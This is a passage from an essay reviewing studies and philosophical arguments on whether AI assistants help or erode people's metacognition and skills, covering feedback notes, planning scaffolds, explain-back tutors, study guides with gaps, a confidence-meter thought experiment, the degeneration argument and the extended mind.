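A record of unaided work would show people what they can do without an assistant, but few people will keep one. An assistant could keep part of this record for them, since the software already stores what they asked for and when. It could also ask users what they think before it answers, or ask them to explain an answer back to it. These features might improve people's judgement only while they use the assistant, or the improvement might last afterwards or even extend to other tasks.

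Most of the designs researchers have tested leave the answer freely available and try to change what people notice about their own thinking, unlike cognitive forcing functions and tutors that withhold answers. Some changed how people worked or how much they learned, but there is little evidence so far that any made people better at judging themselves once the support was gone.

### The metacognition paradox

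In *The Metacognition Paradox*, Forshaw argues that people who work with generative AI need more metacognition but have fewer occasions to use it. People are more likely to reflect on their thinking when something prompts them to, when they have time away from the task, when they recognise that the situation calls for it, and when they notice feelings such as confusion. Someone drawing up a budget alone may find that two totals don't match, feel stuck and realise that they have misunderstood one of the costs. If an assistant produces the budget in seconds, they never get stuck, but the budget may still reflect the same misunderstanding.

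They also have more to judge, because they need to monitor the assistant's reasoning as well as their own. Forshaw calls this "double metacognition".

The claim that assistants remove occasions to reflect fits the trial with developers learning Trio, where those without AI had more errors to puzzle over. It is less clear that this makes people worse at judging their own performance. Forshaw cites the LSAT experiments, but in the randomised comparison, people working alone estimated their scores no more accurately than people with ChatGPT. Those working alone had plenty of chances to get stuck and feel confused, but this doesn't seem to have improved their estimates.

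Forshaw proposes five design principles. An assistant should ask for the user's own view before giving an answer, show its assumptions and the alternatives, and pause at points where the work could go in a different direction. It should also point out uncertainty before the user settles on an answer, and ask users who want help what they already know and where they are stuck. Forshaw has not tested these principles and warns that people may start to dismiss prompts that become predictable.

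### Feedback on how people use the assistant

*Designing Against Deskilling* reports the largest test of such a design, an experiment from August 2026 with 704 adults in the United Kingdom. They practised ten fraction problems, saw the correct solution after each one, and then took a six-question test without AI. The assistant ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. It explained how to approach a problem but gave the complete answer only to people who asked for it.

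The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One practised without AI, and another had only the assistant. The other three had the assistant plus feedback, a reward for using it less, or both.

The feedback was a short note after each practice problem, which a language model wrote after reading the person's chat. It had three parts:

- **"How you used the assistant"** described what the person had asked for, for example that they had requested the full solution soon after seeing the problem.
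- **"What that meant for your practice"** explained the consequence, for example that they had practised reading a solution but not producing one.
- **"Something to notice"** raised a point that only they could judge, such as whether they could have named the first step themselves.

A bar below each note showed who had done the work, on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The notes never mentioned whether an answer was right. They were meant to help people monitor how they were working and use that to control what they asked for next.

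The reward was points with no cash value. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person used no AI or asked only for guidance, 5 if they asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they asked for the complete answer.

| Group | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the answer | Practice score | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | n/a | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 77% | 62% |
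| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 138 | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and reward | 139 | 10% | 78% | 64% |

The two groups that got feedback had roughly half the odds of asking for the answer to a given problem, compared with the two groups that had AI but no feedback (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00). Their odds of getting a test question right were about 50% higher (odds ratio 1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33).

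Both results are statistically significant because the researchers had decided in advance to use one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. Both would narrowly miss the usual threshold in ordinary two-sided tests. A simpler analysis of the same data found that people with feedback asked for answers on 5 percentage points fewer problems (interval 1 to 9) and scored 5 points higher on the test (interval −0.1 to 10.7). The evidence is therefore fairly good that feedback reduced answer offloading, but weaker that it improved test scores.

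Feedback also did not clearly help people learn more than they would have without AI. The group with feedback alone scored 67%, compared with 65% for the group that practised without AI. At best, the notes let people use an assistant without learning less.

### How the feedback worked

Feedback did not stop people from trying answer offloading, but people with feedback were less likely to repeat it. About 38% of the group with feedback alone asked for at least one complete answer, compared with 39% of the group with AI only. After asking for a complete answer, people with feedback asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without feedback.

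The drop in requests seems too small to explain the whole gain on the test. On average, people with feedback asked for about half an answer fewer over the nine problems that counted, and got about a third of a question more right out of six on the test. People who asked for more answers did worse. Even if asking caused all of that difference, the drop in requests would account for just under half of the gain. It probably accounts for less, because people who are weak at fractions have more reason to ask. The feedback notes may have made people pay closer attention to every problem, or part of the gain may be chance.

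The reward had no significant effect on either outcome. The odds ratio was 0.66 for asking for answers (interval 0.31 to 1.40) and 0.76 for correct test answers (interval 0.50 to 1.18), so if anything people with the reward did worse on the test. They used the assistant on fewer problems, but when they used it, they asked for the complete answer 63% of the time, compared with 51% in the group with feedback alone. The reward seems to have discouraged people from asking for help in general, even though they lost nothing by asking for guidance. Real money might have worked better, as it may have in the reminder experiments described earlier.

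### Better behaviour without better self-knowledge

Before the test, people predicted how many of the six questions they would get right, and after each answer they rated their confidence. The feedback groups' predictions and confidence ratings were not detectably more accurate, so these measures provided no evidence that the notes improved monitoring.

| Group | Average underestimate of test score, out of 6 | Mean AUC |
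|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| AI only | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| AI with feedback | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| AI with reward | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| AI with feedback and reward | 0.55 | 0.72 |

People therefore changed their behavior without any measured gain in how well they judged their own understanding. This could be because the notes described how people had worked, not how well they understood fractions. For example, someone who notices that they have asked for three answers in a row can decide to try the next problem alone without getting any better at predicting their score.

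The measures were also too weak to rule out an improvement. Each person answered only six questions, far fewer than the 100 Rahnev recommends for comparing individuals, and the researchers had to exclude 303 people from the AUC analysis because those people got every question right or every question wrong. Every group underestimated its score on average, so there was no general overconfidence for the notes to correct.

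People may instead have guessed what the researchers wanted and gone along with it. To avoid this, the researchers instructed the model never to suggest that one way of working was better than another. But the same instructions describe bringing one's own work to the assistant for checking as "exactly the behaviour these notes exist to encourage", and people could easily read the bar as a score. If people were only trying to please the researchers, the notes might still be useful in a classroom, but students would be following a hint from the teacher rather than improving their metacognition.

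People took the test without the assistant or the notes, so any gain in scores lasted at least a few minutes after they lost access to both. But the researchers measured the drop in answer offloading only while people were receiving notes, so nobody knows whether the same people would ask an ordinary chatbot for fewer answers the next day.

The results may also depend on how this assistant behaved. Many assistants solve a problem as soon as someone pastes it in, so their users never have to decide whether to ask for the answer. Notes might help more with such assistants because people would be offloading more work, or they might help less because the solution would already be on the screen.

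A similar approach shows writers how much of the assistant's text has ended up in their own. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, found that people who saw a complete AI response wrote text closer to it in wording and sentiment. They then built an editor that displays this similarity as people write. It targets monitoring, specifically people's sense of how much of the work is theirs. Four students tried it while thinking aloud, and their comments suggest that it made them more aware of what they were reusing. A study of four people can show whether users understand the display, but it is too small to show whether the display changes how they write.

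### Planning before the assistant writes

Tankelevitch and several of the same Microsoft colleagues have since tested a design based on their comparison of the AI user to a delegating manager. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 people in the United States wrote two briefs with GPT-5.3, one advising a city on whether to give its employees a four-day week and the other advising a company on introducing hybrid work.

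For the first brief, about half of the participants had a "scaffold", a temporary support that made them plan. When they typed a request, a panel prompted them for their message, its readers, what those readers should do as a result, and how long and detailed the brief should be. A second panel then offered ways to analyse the problem, possible structures, and points to consider. The assistant wrote a draft only after these steps. The scaffold targeted control, specifically setting goals and dividing up a task. Everyone still used GPT-5.3 for the second brief, but without the scaffold.

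| | First brief, no scaffold | First brief, scaffold | Second brief, never had scaffold | Second brief, had it before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in minutes | 16.4 | 27.8 | 10.6 | 10.8 |
| Mental load, from 1 to 10 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Recalled a topic three days later | 46% | 65% | 38% | 54% |

People with the scaffold wrote slightly better briefs, scoring 0.09 points higher on the first and 0.07 points higher on the second on a scale from 1 to 4, or about 0.3 and 0.2 standard deviations. GPT-5.4 marked the briefs after the researchers removed all formatting, because the model seemed to give higher marks to briefs with many headings. Human raters marked 107 of the briefs, and the differences in their marks were larger, at about 0.4 points each time. But they read the formatted versions, and briefs written with the scaffold had more headings, which may have raised the human marks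 too.

An extra 11 minutes is a long time for such a small improvement in one brief. The scaffold would be more worthwhile if people kept planning without it, and the second brief suggests that they did, at least for the rest of the session. They stated clearer goals and divided up the work more in their prompts for that brief, which scored 14.4 out of 39, compared with 11.1 for the other group. They were also somewhat less likely to paste in the task description and leave the planning to the assistant (37% compared with 44%).

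This is reasonable evidence that practice with a scaffold can improve how people direct an assistant shortly afterward. Nobody wrote a brief without AI, so the study doesn't show what participants could write alone. The researchers also didn't measure calibration, meaning how well people's confidence matched the quality of their work. Participants reported breaking the first task into smaller steps. They didn't report setting clearer goals, although their prompts for the second brief had them, so they may have improved without noticing.

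The results on memory are weaker than they look in the table. Only 159 people returned for the follow-up, and those who had used the scaffold had spent much longer on their first brief. Participants only had to name the topic of each brief. Kewenig and colleagues accepted either topic for either brief, in case people had mixed up the order. Someone who remembered only the four-day week could therefore get credit for both, so the result for the second brief adds little to the result for the first.

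People with the scaffold rated the AI a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control of it, even though the scaffold had improved their work.

### Explaining an answer back

Explaining something in one's own words is a good way to find out whether one understands it. Eleftheriou and colleagues built this into one of the three designs that they compared with a standard chatbot. All of the designs used the model Llama 4 Maverick, and each targeted a different habit:

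- **Future-self explanations** asked students to explain the assistant's answer in their own words, then corrected any misunderstanding. The aim was to help them monitor what they had understood.
- **Contrastive learning** presented counterarguments and plausible wrong answers, so that students would question their first view.
- **Guided hints** led students through a problem one step at a time. The assistant ignored requests for the final answer unless a student pressed a button for it.

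The 85 participants each used either the standard chatbot or one of these designs. They had a few minutes to learn an academic concept and somewhat longer to solve a puzzle with coins and a balance scale. After each task they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded.

On the concept task, students with the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 but scored 1.90 out of 3. Those who explained answers back rated theirs lower, at 4.32, and scored higher, at 2.36. With both scales converted to 0–100, the gap between rating and score is 28 points with the standard chatbot and 4 points when students explained answers back. Eleftheriou and colleagues conclude that explaining back aligned perceived and actual understanding better than the other designs.

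However, a rating of 4 out of 5 for understanding isn't a prediction of 75% on a test, so we can't be sure what a gap of zero would mean. The average gap could also be zero when individuals are badly wrong, for example if half of them overrated themselves and the other half underrated themselves by the same amount. To show that explaining back improves calibration, the researchers would have to ask students to predict their marks and compare each prediction with the result.

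The mechanism is still plausible. One student described scrolling back up to check whether their explanation was right, which is the kind of monitoring the design was meant to prompt. Others missed the request to explain because it looked like part of the assistant's answer.

Students with guided hints learned the most, scoring 1.14 standard deviations higher on the puzzle than those with the standard chatbot. The difference is very large, but the estimate is imprecise because each group had only about 21 people. The students with hints also rated the puzzle as slightly less work than any other group did, so a design that makes people think needn't feel harder. They hardly ever used the buttons for hints and solutions.

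The experiment can't show that explaining, contrasting or hinting made the difference, because all three designs also gave shorter answers than the standard chatbot and included quizzes and summaries that it lacked. A standard chatbot with brief answers and a quiz might have done just as well. The researchers measured understanding straight after each task and did not test whether students could later solve a new puzzle without the assistant.

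### Study guides with gaps

An assistant can also help people judge their own understanding by preparing material that tests them. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, Klopukh (2026) had 273 students read six passages on science topics. They then had five minutes to study each passage again. One group only reread the passage, a second also had a study guide written by ChatGPT, and a third also had a guide with 20 missing words or phrases to fill in from menus. At the end, everyone took a 78-question test without the passages or guides.

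The guides did not improve test scores. Students predicted their scores twice, after the first reading and again after studying, and here the guide with gaps made a difference. The table shows how far their predictions were above their actual scores:

| | After first reading | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 5 points | 11 points |
| Plain guide | 8 points | 15 points |
| Guide with gaps | 6 points | 6 points |

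Studying a passage again made most students more overconfident, whether they reread it or used the plain guide. The guide with gaps kept their overconfidence from rising but did not reduce it, so the AI study materials did not improve students' judgement of their comprehension.

The most likely reason is that students notice what they don't know when they have to fill in a gap, but can miss it when they read a finished summary. But the average student didn't fill in all 20 gaps in the five minutes, and running out of time may also have lowered their confidence. A drop for this reason would still have made their confidence more accurate, but only because they were overconfident. It would harm students who already underrated themselves.

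A better measure is whether students could tell which passages they would do well on, because being less confident about every passage would not help with that. Students who used the guide with gaps were slightly better at this than the others, but the evidence is weak. Students predicted how they would do on a test without any help, which is the judgement they need when deciding whether to study more. The thesis did not test whether they became better at judging passages they studied without a guide.

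The students never used ChatGPT themselves, and a teacher could have written the same guides. Klopukh also had to correct the guides by hand, for instance where none of the options for a gap was right. But with AI, any student can now get such a guide for any text in seconds. Students may not choose a guide with gaps, since those given one enjoyed studying less than those given the plain guide.

### Correcting confidence directly

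Ma and colleagues (2024), in *"Are You Really Sure?"*, tried to calibrate people's confidence in their own decisions. They found that this improved the results people achieved with an AI and, in some respects, made their reliance on it more rational. The photograph experiment described earlier only compared people who already differed in calibration. Because this study tried to change calibration, it supports the idea that calibration itself helps. However, the finding concerns decisions made with an AI, not how well people judge themselves without one.

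Von Zahn and colleagues (2025) use explanations to show people where their reasoning differs from the AI's. Suppose a loan officer expects an applicant to repay because their salary is high, but the AI's explanation gives most weight to two missed payments. This gives the officer a specific reason to reconsider, which a prediction alone would not. The officer may have overlooked the missed payments, or may know that a bank error caused them.

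Koch's second prediction is that this kind of explanation improves calibration more than a merely fluent one. That depends on the AI's reasoning being good enough to learn from. If the AI has relied on something irrelevant, the officer may lose confidence in a correct decision. If the officer and the AI rely on the same misleading clue, the explanation will show no difference between them, and the officer may become more confident in a mistake. People also have to engage with the comparison, and in the experiment by Eleftheriou and colleagues, students with the contrastive design answered only about a third of the quizzes they were offered.

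### A perfect confidence meter

Forshaw warns that an assistant that continuously prompts people could replace the ability it is supposed to develop. One way to test this worry is to imagine a meter that shows a student, Maya, how likely each of her answers is to be right.

Maya answers 100 statistics questions. On 60 of them she knows the method, and gets 54 right. On the other 40 she is half guessing, and gets 20 right. The meter shows 90% for every answer of the first kind and 50% for every answer of the second. It is perfect in the sense that its figures match how often she is right and use everything there is to know about her abilities. (If it showed only 0% and 100%, it would simply be marking her answers.)

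Maya has made 26 mistakes and has time to recheck 40 answers. If she rechecked 40 at random, she would find about 10 of the mistakes. Suppose that before she had the meter, she would have found 14 by rechecking the answers she doubted most. With the meter, she rechecks the 40 answers marked 50% and finds 20.

After a term, the meter is gone and Maya takes a similar test. If she finds more than 14 mistakes, she has learned something from the meter. If she finds 14, it helped her while she had it and then left her as she was. If she finds fewer, she has lost some of her ability to monitor her own work. (A real study would need a comparison group without the meter, because a term of statistics might change her judgement anyway.)

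The meter's effect probably depends on when she looks at it. If she reads it before forming her own view, she gets no practice at judging her answers, just as copying "11/20" would give her no practice at fractions. If she commits to her own rating first, she learns something from each disagreement with the meter, for example that she is overconfident on probability questions. Ngai and Gilbert's experiments support this, since practice at predicting one's own memory helped only when feedback followed.

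Maya might also retain only the meter's average confidence. In the income experiment by Li and colleagues, people's confidence stayed closer to the AI's average level after the AI was gone. If Maya rates every answer at the meter's average of 74%, she will be perfectly calibrated, since she gets 74 of 100 right, but she can no longer use her ratings to choose which answers to recheck. She will find about 10 mistakes, fewer than before she saw the meter. If a study measured only calibration, the meter would appear to have improved her self-knowledge.

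Maya's judgement would decline only if people also need practice to keep this ability and she doesn't get enough of it elsewhere. She still has to judge whether she followed a lecture or remembers a friend's address, which may be enough practice if metacognition is one general ability. But if it is specific to each subject, she could get worse at recognising which of her statistics answers might be wrong while remaining a good judge of everything else.

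The existing experiments show no sign of a decline. People who had received notes on their AI use predicted their test scores about as well as people who hadn't, and people who had used the planning scaffold wrote more deliberate prompts after it was removed. But these results followed a single session, and both the notes and the scaffold left more of the judging to people than the meter does. The notes ended with a point for people to judge, and the scaffold made them state their own goals.

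A trial with a real meter, even an imperfect one, could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign students to see the meter before rating each answer, only afterwards, or not at all. After some weeks, they would remove the meter and have all the students rate at least 100 new answers. If the students who had seen the meter only after rating judged these new answers best, designers could keep the meter but show it a few seconds later.

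## Whether it is bad to depend on an assistant for thinking

If students got worse at judging their own answers after a term with a confidence meter, they could keep using the meter. Some people would consider the loss of skill harmless, and others would consider it serious. Experiments alone can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what people need their abilities for and whether some abilities are worth having even when nobody needs them.

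### The degeneration argument

A common argument against depending on assistants goes like this:

1. People who use assistants exercise certain capacities less.
2. Capacities that people exercise less become weaker.
3. Those capacities are valuable.
4. Nothing makes up for the loss, whether practice in other activities or the benefits of the assistant.
5. Therefore, using assistants leaves people worse off.

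In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher (2018) calls this kind of objection the degeneration argument. He discusses Nicholas Carr's version in *The Glass Cage* (2014), a critique of automation, and compares it with a much older complaint about writing.

The complaint comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who criticises the god that invented writing. The king predicts that people will trust written words and stop practising their memory, so he calls writing "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding". He adds that readers will have "the appearance of wisdom, not true wisdom", because they will read many things without being taught and seem to know what they don't.

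People who defend new technology often quote this passage to show how silly such worries later seem. Writing let people preserve ideas and build on them, and hardly anyone wishes it had not been invented. Danaher gives two reasons why this doesn't answer critics of AI. Assistants may affect people's thinking differently from writing, and we know only in hindsight that writing turned out well. In an earlier article on the website of IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), Danaher adds that people have so far found new uses for their minds after each invention, but might not if machines become better than people at every mental task.

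The king makes two complaints about writing, that it weakens memory and that it makes people seem wise when they aren't. People gained far more from writing than they lost, which answers the first complaint. It doesn't answer the second, which is close to a complaint about metacognition, because people with excellent books can still mistake what they have read for what they understand. Experiments with chatbots point both ways. Fluent explanations made some students overestimate their understanding, while others who had practised with an AI expected to do worse alone.

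### Whether the premises hold

Some uses of an assistant make people exercise their capacities less, but others don't. The design researcher Donald Norman argued in 1991 that tools change what people have to do. Someone with a to-do list no longer has to search their memory for tasks, but they have to write the list, keep it somewhere and look at it. Someone who asks an assistant for a draft does less writing but has to explain what they want and judge the result. People also ask assistants to do things they would never have done themselves. A chemist who was never going to learn Japanese loses no practice by having an assistant translate a Japanese paper.

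Carr argues that abilities weaken when people don't use them, and cites research by Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues. They had people solve a puzzle about getting a group of missionaries across a river in as few trips as possible without cannibals eating them. One group used software that showed which moves the rules allowed, and the other got no help. The group with help was faster at first, but the group without it made fewer wrong moves in the long run and, eight months later, better remembered how to solve the puzzle.

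This is evidence that help can stop people from learning a puzzle, not that it makes them lose an ability they already have. The evidence for skill loss is weaker and varies from case to case. Accountants seem to have forgotten procedures that software had carried out for years, but the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether doctors who kept practising lost skill. Danaher accepts that people probably get worse at tasks they stop doing, but points out that this affects only those tasks.

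The argument counts against assistants in general only if the weakening spreads to other kinds of thinking. Carr and others argue that the internet has left people unable to concentrate, so assistants weaken minds that are already weak. They can cite research by Clifford Nass, who found that people who constantly juggle several media are worse at focusing when they need to. But easily distracted people may be more drawn to juggling media. The research is also about distraction, which an assistant might reduce by handling someone's messages.

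Danaher mainly objects to the assumption that any weakened capacity is a loss. When Danaher's bank started sorting payments into categories and suggesting a budget, Danaher stopped keeping a mental record of spending and probably became worse at it. But Danaher saved more each month and had never enjoyed the task, so nothing of value seems to have been lost.

The last premise, that nothing makes up for the loss, conflicts with a famous argument by the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. In 1911 he argued that civilisation advances as people become able to do more things without thinking about them. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which an army has to save for decisive moments. By this reasoning, people who leave trivial tasks to an assistant have more thought to give to important ones. Carr replies that they may be unable to think about the important ones because they will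 have lost the habit.

Both predictions depend on what people do with the effort they save. An experiment by Contractor and Reyes offers a little evidence for Whitehead's side. Students with AI spent less time drafting and more time reading, and learned more. Danaher also cites research suggesting that people who are short of money or time have less attention left for other problems. An assistant that handled their paperwork might give some of that attention back.

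Danaher concludes that the argument raises a real concern but isn't a decisive objection. Danaher thinks it is probably best to avoid an assistant when a task is valuable in itself, the weakening is likely to be widespread and the practical benefits are slight. In other cases, the harm is easy to exaggerate.

That verdict fits the assistants of 2018, such as Siri and Cortana, better than current ones. Danaher could treat each task separately because those assistants did narrow jobs like booking appointments. Today one assistant may plan a person's week, write their emails and explain their medical results. That makes it harder to assume the person will get enough practice elsewhere, although nobody has measured whether they do.

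### Complementary and competitive aids

In a 2016 article for the magazine Nautilus, the complexity scientist David Krakauer divided cognitive artifacts, the objects people make to help them remember, search or calculate, into two kinds. Complementary artifacts are like teachers, because they leave people more capable even after they put them away. Expert abacus users, for example, can calculate with an imagined abacus. Competitive artifacts, such as calculators, help people only while they have them. Without them, he wrote, we are "no better than when we started".

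Krakauer counts maps as complementary, because cartographers memorise them, and satellite navigation and machine learning as competitive. Chatbots such as ChatGPT came later, but they would presumably belong with machine learning. Yet people can use any of these aids in either way:

| Aid | Krakauer's classification | A use that could leave people more able | A use that probably wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
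| Abacus | Complementary | Practising until one can picture the beads | Following written instructions for a single sum |
| Map | Complementary | Studying a city's layout before walking through it | Tracing one route and forgetting it |
| Satellite navigation | Competitive | Guessing each turn before the device announces it | Turning whenever it gives an instruction |
| Chatbot | Competitive, as machine learning | Trying a problem, then asking for a hint | Copying the answer |

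The experiments on learning fit this, since chatbots helped some people learn and hindered others, partly depending on how people used them. So the distinction applies better to ways of using an aid than to the aids themselves.

Krakauer's test also needs a clearer baseline. Suppose a student can solve 4 problems out of 10, and a month later can solve 5 after practising with a chatbot, but would have solved 7 after practising alone. The student has improved, so by Krakauer's test the chatbot isn't competitive, even though they solve two fewer problems than they would have without it. Anyone worried about lost learning should compare the student with similar students who practised without the chatbot, as the trials do.

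In the IEET article, Danaher calls the distinction useful but too simple, and suggests a spectrum between the two kinds. Danaher also thinks Krakauer's examples of complementary aids are all like training wheels, which people eventually remove. A notepad and pen are different because Danaher thinks much better with them and can't replace them with an imagined notepad, but they don't do the thinking either. Some uses of an assistant may be similar, such as talking through an argument to find out what one believes.

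The novelist R. Scott Bakker, whom Danaher quotes, makes the more basic criticism that every tool involves trade-offs, so knowing that an aid is competitive doesn't tell us whether it is bad. Writing looks competitive, because people who lose their notes don't remember what was in them. Reading glasses don't improve anyone's eyesight, and people don't object to them for that reason.

Danaher agrees that using a competitive aid can't be wrong in itself, and takes Krakauer to mean that the harm comes when people use too many. But Danaher rejects the idea that we should welcome these aids because earlier ones turned out well. Krakauer was still calling for complementary technologies in a later interview with The Generalist, *Can Humans Stay Smart in the Age of AI*.

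### Assistants as part of the mind

A more radical reply to the degeneration argument is that people who use a reliable tool haven't lost anything, because the tool is part of their mind. On this view, testing them without the tool is as unfair as testing someone with part of their brain switched off.

The idea comes from Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, which is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga wants to go too, and remembers the address. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same about Otto, because his notebook plays the same role as her memory.

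Clark and Chalmers make a similar argument about thinking. Players of the video game Tetris have to fit falling shapes into gaps. It takes them about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape in their head, but only about 300 to choose the rotation button and turn the shape on the screen. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that we would call this process thinking if it happened in the head, so we should also call it thinking when it happens on the screen.

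*AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) applies the idea of the extended mind to AI. It distinguishes extending one's mind with a tool from handing the tool the whole job, and from learning to do the job without it. Translation can involve all three. A person extends their mind when they work through the text with the tool, correcting its mistakes and deciding which sentences to give it. Someone who has the tool translate a whole novel has outsourced the work, and the tool is no more a part of their mind than a hired translator would be. Someone who studies the translation and picks up better phrasing has learned something they can use without the tool.

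This means the reply doesn't cover people who only ask for complete answers. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition of an extender also requires that people lose at least all the benefit it gave them when it is removed. If they lose more than that, their own ability has atrophied. Suppose someone correctly translates 60 out of 100 sentences alone and 85 with a tool. If they still get 60 right without it a year later, the tool has extended their mind and done no damage. If they get only 50 right, they have also lost some of their own skill. We can distinguish these cases only by testing the person alone, so unaided performance still matters even if we accept the extended mind.

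### An assistant in place of Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he automatically accepts that information, and he wrote it down because he had already accepted it. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. In 1998 they thought the internet would usually fail to meet these criteria, except for someone "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting", which describes many more people now.

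An assistant on a phone is usually available. It is sometimes offline, but Clark and Chalmers don't think occasional gaps matter, since Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep. Someone who asks an assistant about every email may use it almost as regularly as Otto uses his notebook, but someone who uses it twice a week doesn't.

The trust condition is harder for an assistant to meet. Otto can accept his notes automatically because he wrote them after deciding they were true. A user who accepts an assistant's answers automatically will over-rely on it whenever it is wrong. If they check its answers first, as they should when mistakes would be serious, they are treating it as a source of advice, and it no longer meets the condition. So the most careful users have the weakest case for calling an assistant part of their mind. An assistant avoids this problem if it only stores and retrieves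 the user's own notes.

A company can also replace the model behind an assistant overnight, whereas only Otto writes in his notebook. Suppose the old model's answer was that a medicine is safe with alcohol, and the new model's answer is that it isn't. If the assistant's answers were the user's beliefs, the company would have changed the user's mind without the user noticing. It seems more natural to say that the user had a habit of asking the assistant, and that its answer changed.

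Clark and Chalmers could reply that the mere possibility of a surgeon tampering with Inga's brain doesn't mean that she lacks beliefs. But companies routinely update their models as part of the service. The reply works better for a model that people download and run on their own computer, since the company that made it can't alter or withdraw that copy.

A company may also withdraw an assistant altogether. New Scientist reports that Clark thinks extending the mind with technology is neither good nor bad in itself, but worries that people who use generative AI and other online services to do so become vulnerable if those services are unavailable. The extended-mind view makes this worry more serious, because if an assistant really were part of its users' minds, withdrawing it would be more like injuring them than ending a subscription. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's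 surroundings may sometimes be as wrong as interfering with the person. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* draws on the same view to examine the place of large technology companies in people's lives.

*Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* considers the more modest description that AI might let people behave *as if* their natural intelligence had improved, without actually improving it. This fits much of the evidence on assistants and doesn't require deciding where the mind ends, which matters little in practice. An employer who wants good translations and always provides an assistant should measure what the translator and assistant do together, while a school that wants its students to understand algebra should test them without one. Hernández-Orallo and Vold support the extended-mind view but still recommend building these tools so that removing them doesn't disable the user.

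### The practical value of a skill

A skill has instrumental value if it helps people get something else they want. One reason to keep a skill that an assistant could replace is that people may need it when the assistant is unavailable. How much practice this justifies depends on how likely they are to lose access and how much harm would follow. Suppose a freelance translator has a 5% chance each year of losing access during an important job, which would cost them £2,000. The expected loss is £100 a year, so it isn't worth spending weeks on practice to prevent it. If an anaesthetist couldn't work out a dose without software, losing access could kill a patient, so regular practice would be well worth it even if the chance were just as small.

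Danaher thinks complete disconnection is rare nowadays, so many people would waste effort preparing for it. They might do better to become expert users of their tools, since that may be what other people reward.

People also need skills to check the assistant. Danaher sees only two practical problems with depending on tools, that people may lose access to them or that the tools may break down. This leaves out wrong answers from an assistant that is working normally, unless those count as breakdowns. Such errors are likely to be more common, and they are harder to deal with because people get no sign that they need their own skill. A driver whose satellite navigation goes blank knows to look for a map, while someone given a plausible but wrong tax calculation may just file it.

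Checking work often takes less skill than doing it. A reader can notice that a letter sounds cold without being able to write a warmer one. But some answers, such as diagnoses, are almost as hard to check as to produce. The case for keeping a skill is therefore strongest where mistakes are serious and hard to spot without it.

As AI improves, a skill can lose its instrumental value. In *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age*, Hernández-Orallo warns against preparing people only for work that AI can't yet do, because there may soon be no such work. If that happened, the remaining reasons to learn a skill would be that people enjoy it or that having it is part of a good life.

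### Skills as part of a good life

Many people would rather climb a mountain than reach the top by helicopter, even though the view is the same. *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (Ferdman, 2025) uses Mount Everest to illustrate perfectionism, the theory that people live well by developing and using their human capacities. The value of reaching the summit comes from the climbing. If some kinds of thinking are like this, a person who gets every answer from an assistant misses the value of working it out, however good the answers are.

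In *Offloading Ourselves*, the founding document of the American Enterprise Institute's Council on AI Ethics, Boyd (2026) contrasts two views of knowledge. One treats it as a means to an end, as in the prediction by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, that people without AI glasses will be at a cognitive disadvantage to their colleagues and competitors. The other is that of Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and in 1894 described education as what makes people free and lets them develop fully as human beings. Boyd asks which kinds of thinking are only about the result, and doesn't claim that every use of knowledge has to fit Douglass's view.

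Whether it is bad to depend on an assistant varies with the task. The philosopher Evan Selinger objects to apps that send affectionate texts automatically, because part of the value of "I miss you" is that the sender is thinking of the other person at that moment. Danaher accepts this as one of the strongest objections to assistants, but notes that it applies only to some messages. The value of "I've landed safely" is in the information, so it doesn't matter if a phone sends it.

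Danaher also raises a puzzle about this objection. People do many things without conscious thought, such as driving home on a familiar road or answering "I love you" with "I love you too" while thinking about something else. If an act's value lies in conscious attention, habit destroys that value just as an app does, yet critics of AI rarely complain about habits.

One possible solution draws on Ferdman's account of skill as control over an activity and the ability to adjust it as it unfolds, though Ferdman doesn't use the account for this purpose. An experienced driver can start paying attention as soon as a child runs into the road, and someone who answers out of habit can stop and say what they mean. But a person who has never learned to drive can't take over from a self-driving car. This suggests that people can reasonably stop attending to a valued activity if they can still take it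 up again.

We can't conclude from this which skills belong to a good life. Danaher leaves the choice partly to individuals and partly to social norms, and wants to keep reading and thinking about philosophy himself. Someone else might be happy to leave philosophy to an assistant but want to cook without a recipe.

### Autonomy

People act autonomously when they choose their own goals and act for their own reasons. They can lose autonomy without losing a skill. Krakauer compares people who follow algorithmic recommendations to the sailors in Homer's *Odyssey* who could still row but no longer wanted to go home after eating the lotus.

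Danaher tests this worry against the philosopher Joseph Raz's three conditions for autonomy: a reason the person can understand, a good enough range of options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. Someone who asks an assistant which of 40 pension funds to choose would need all three to decide autonomously.

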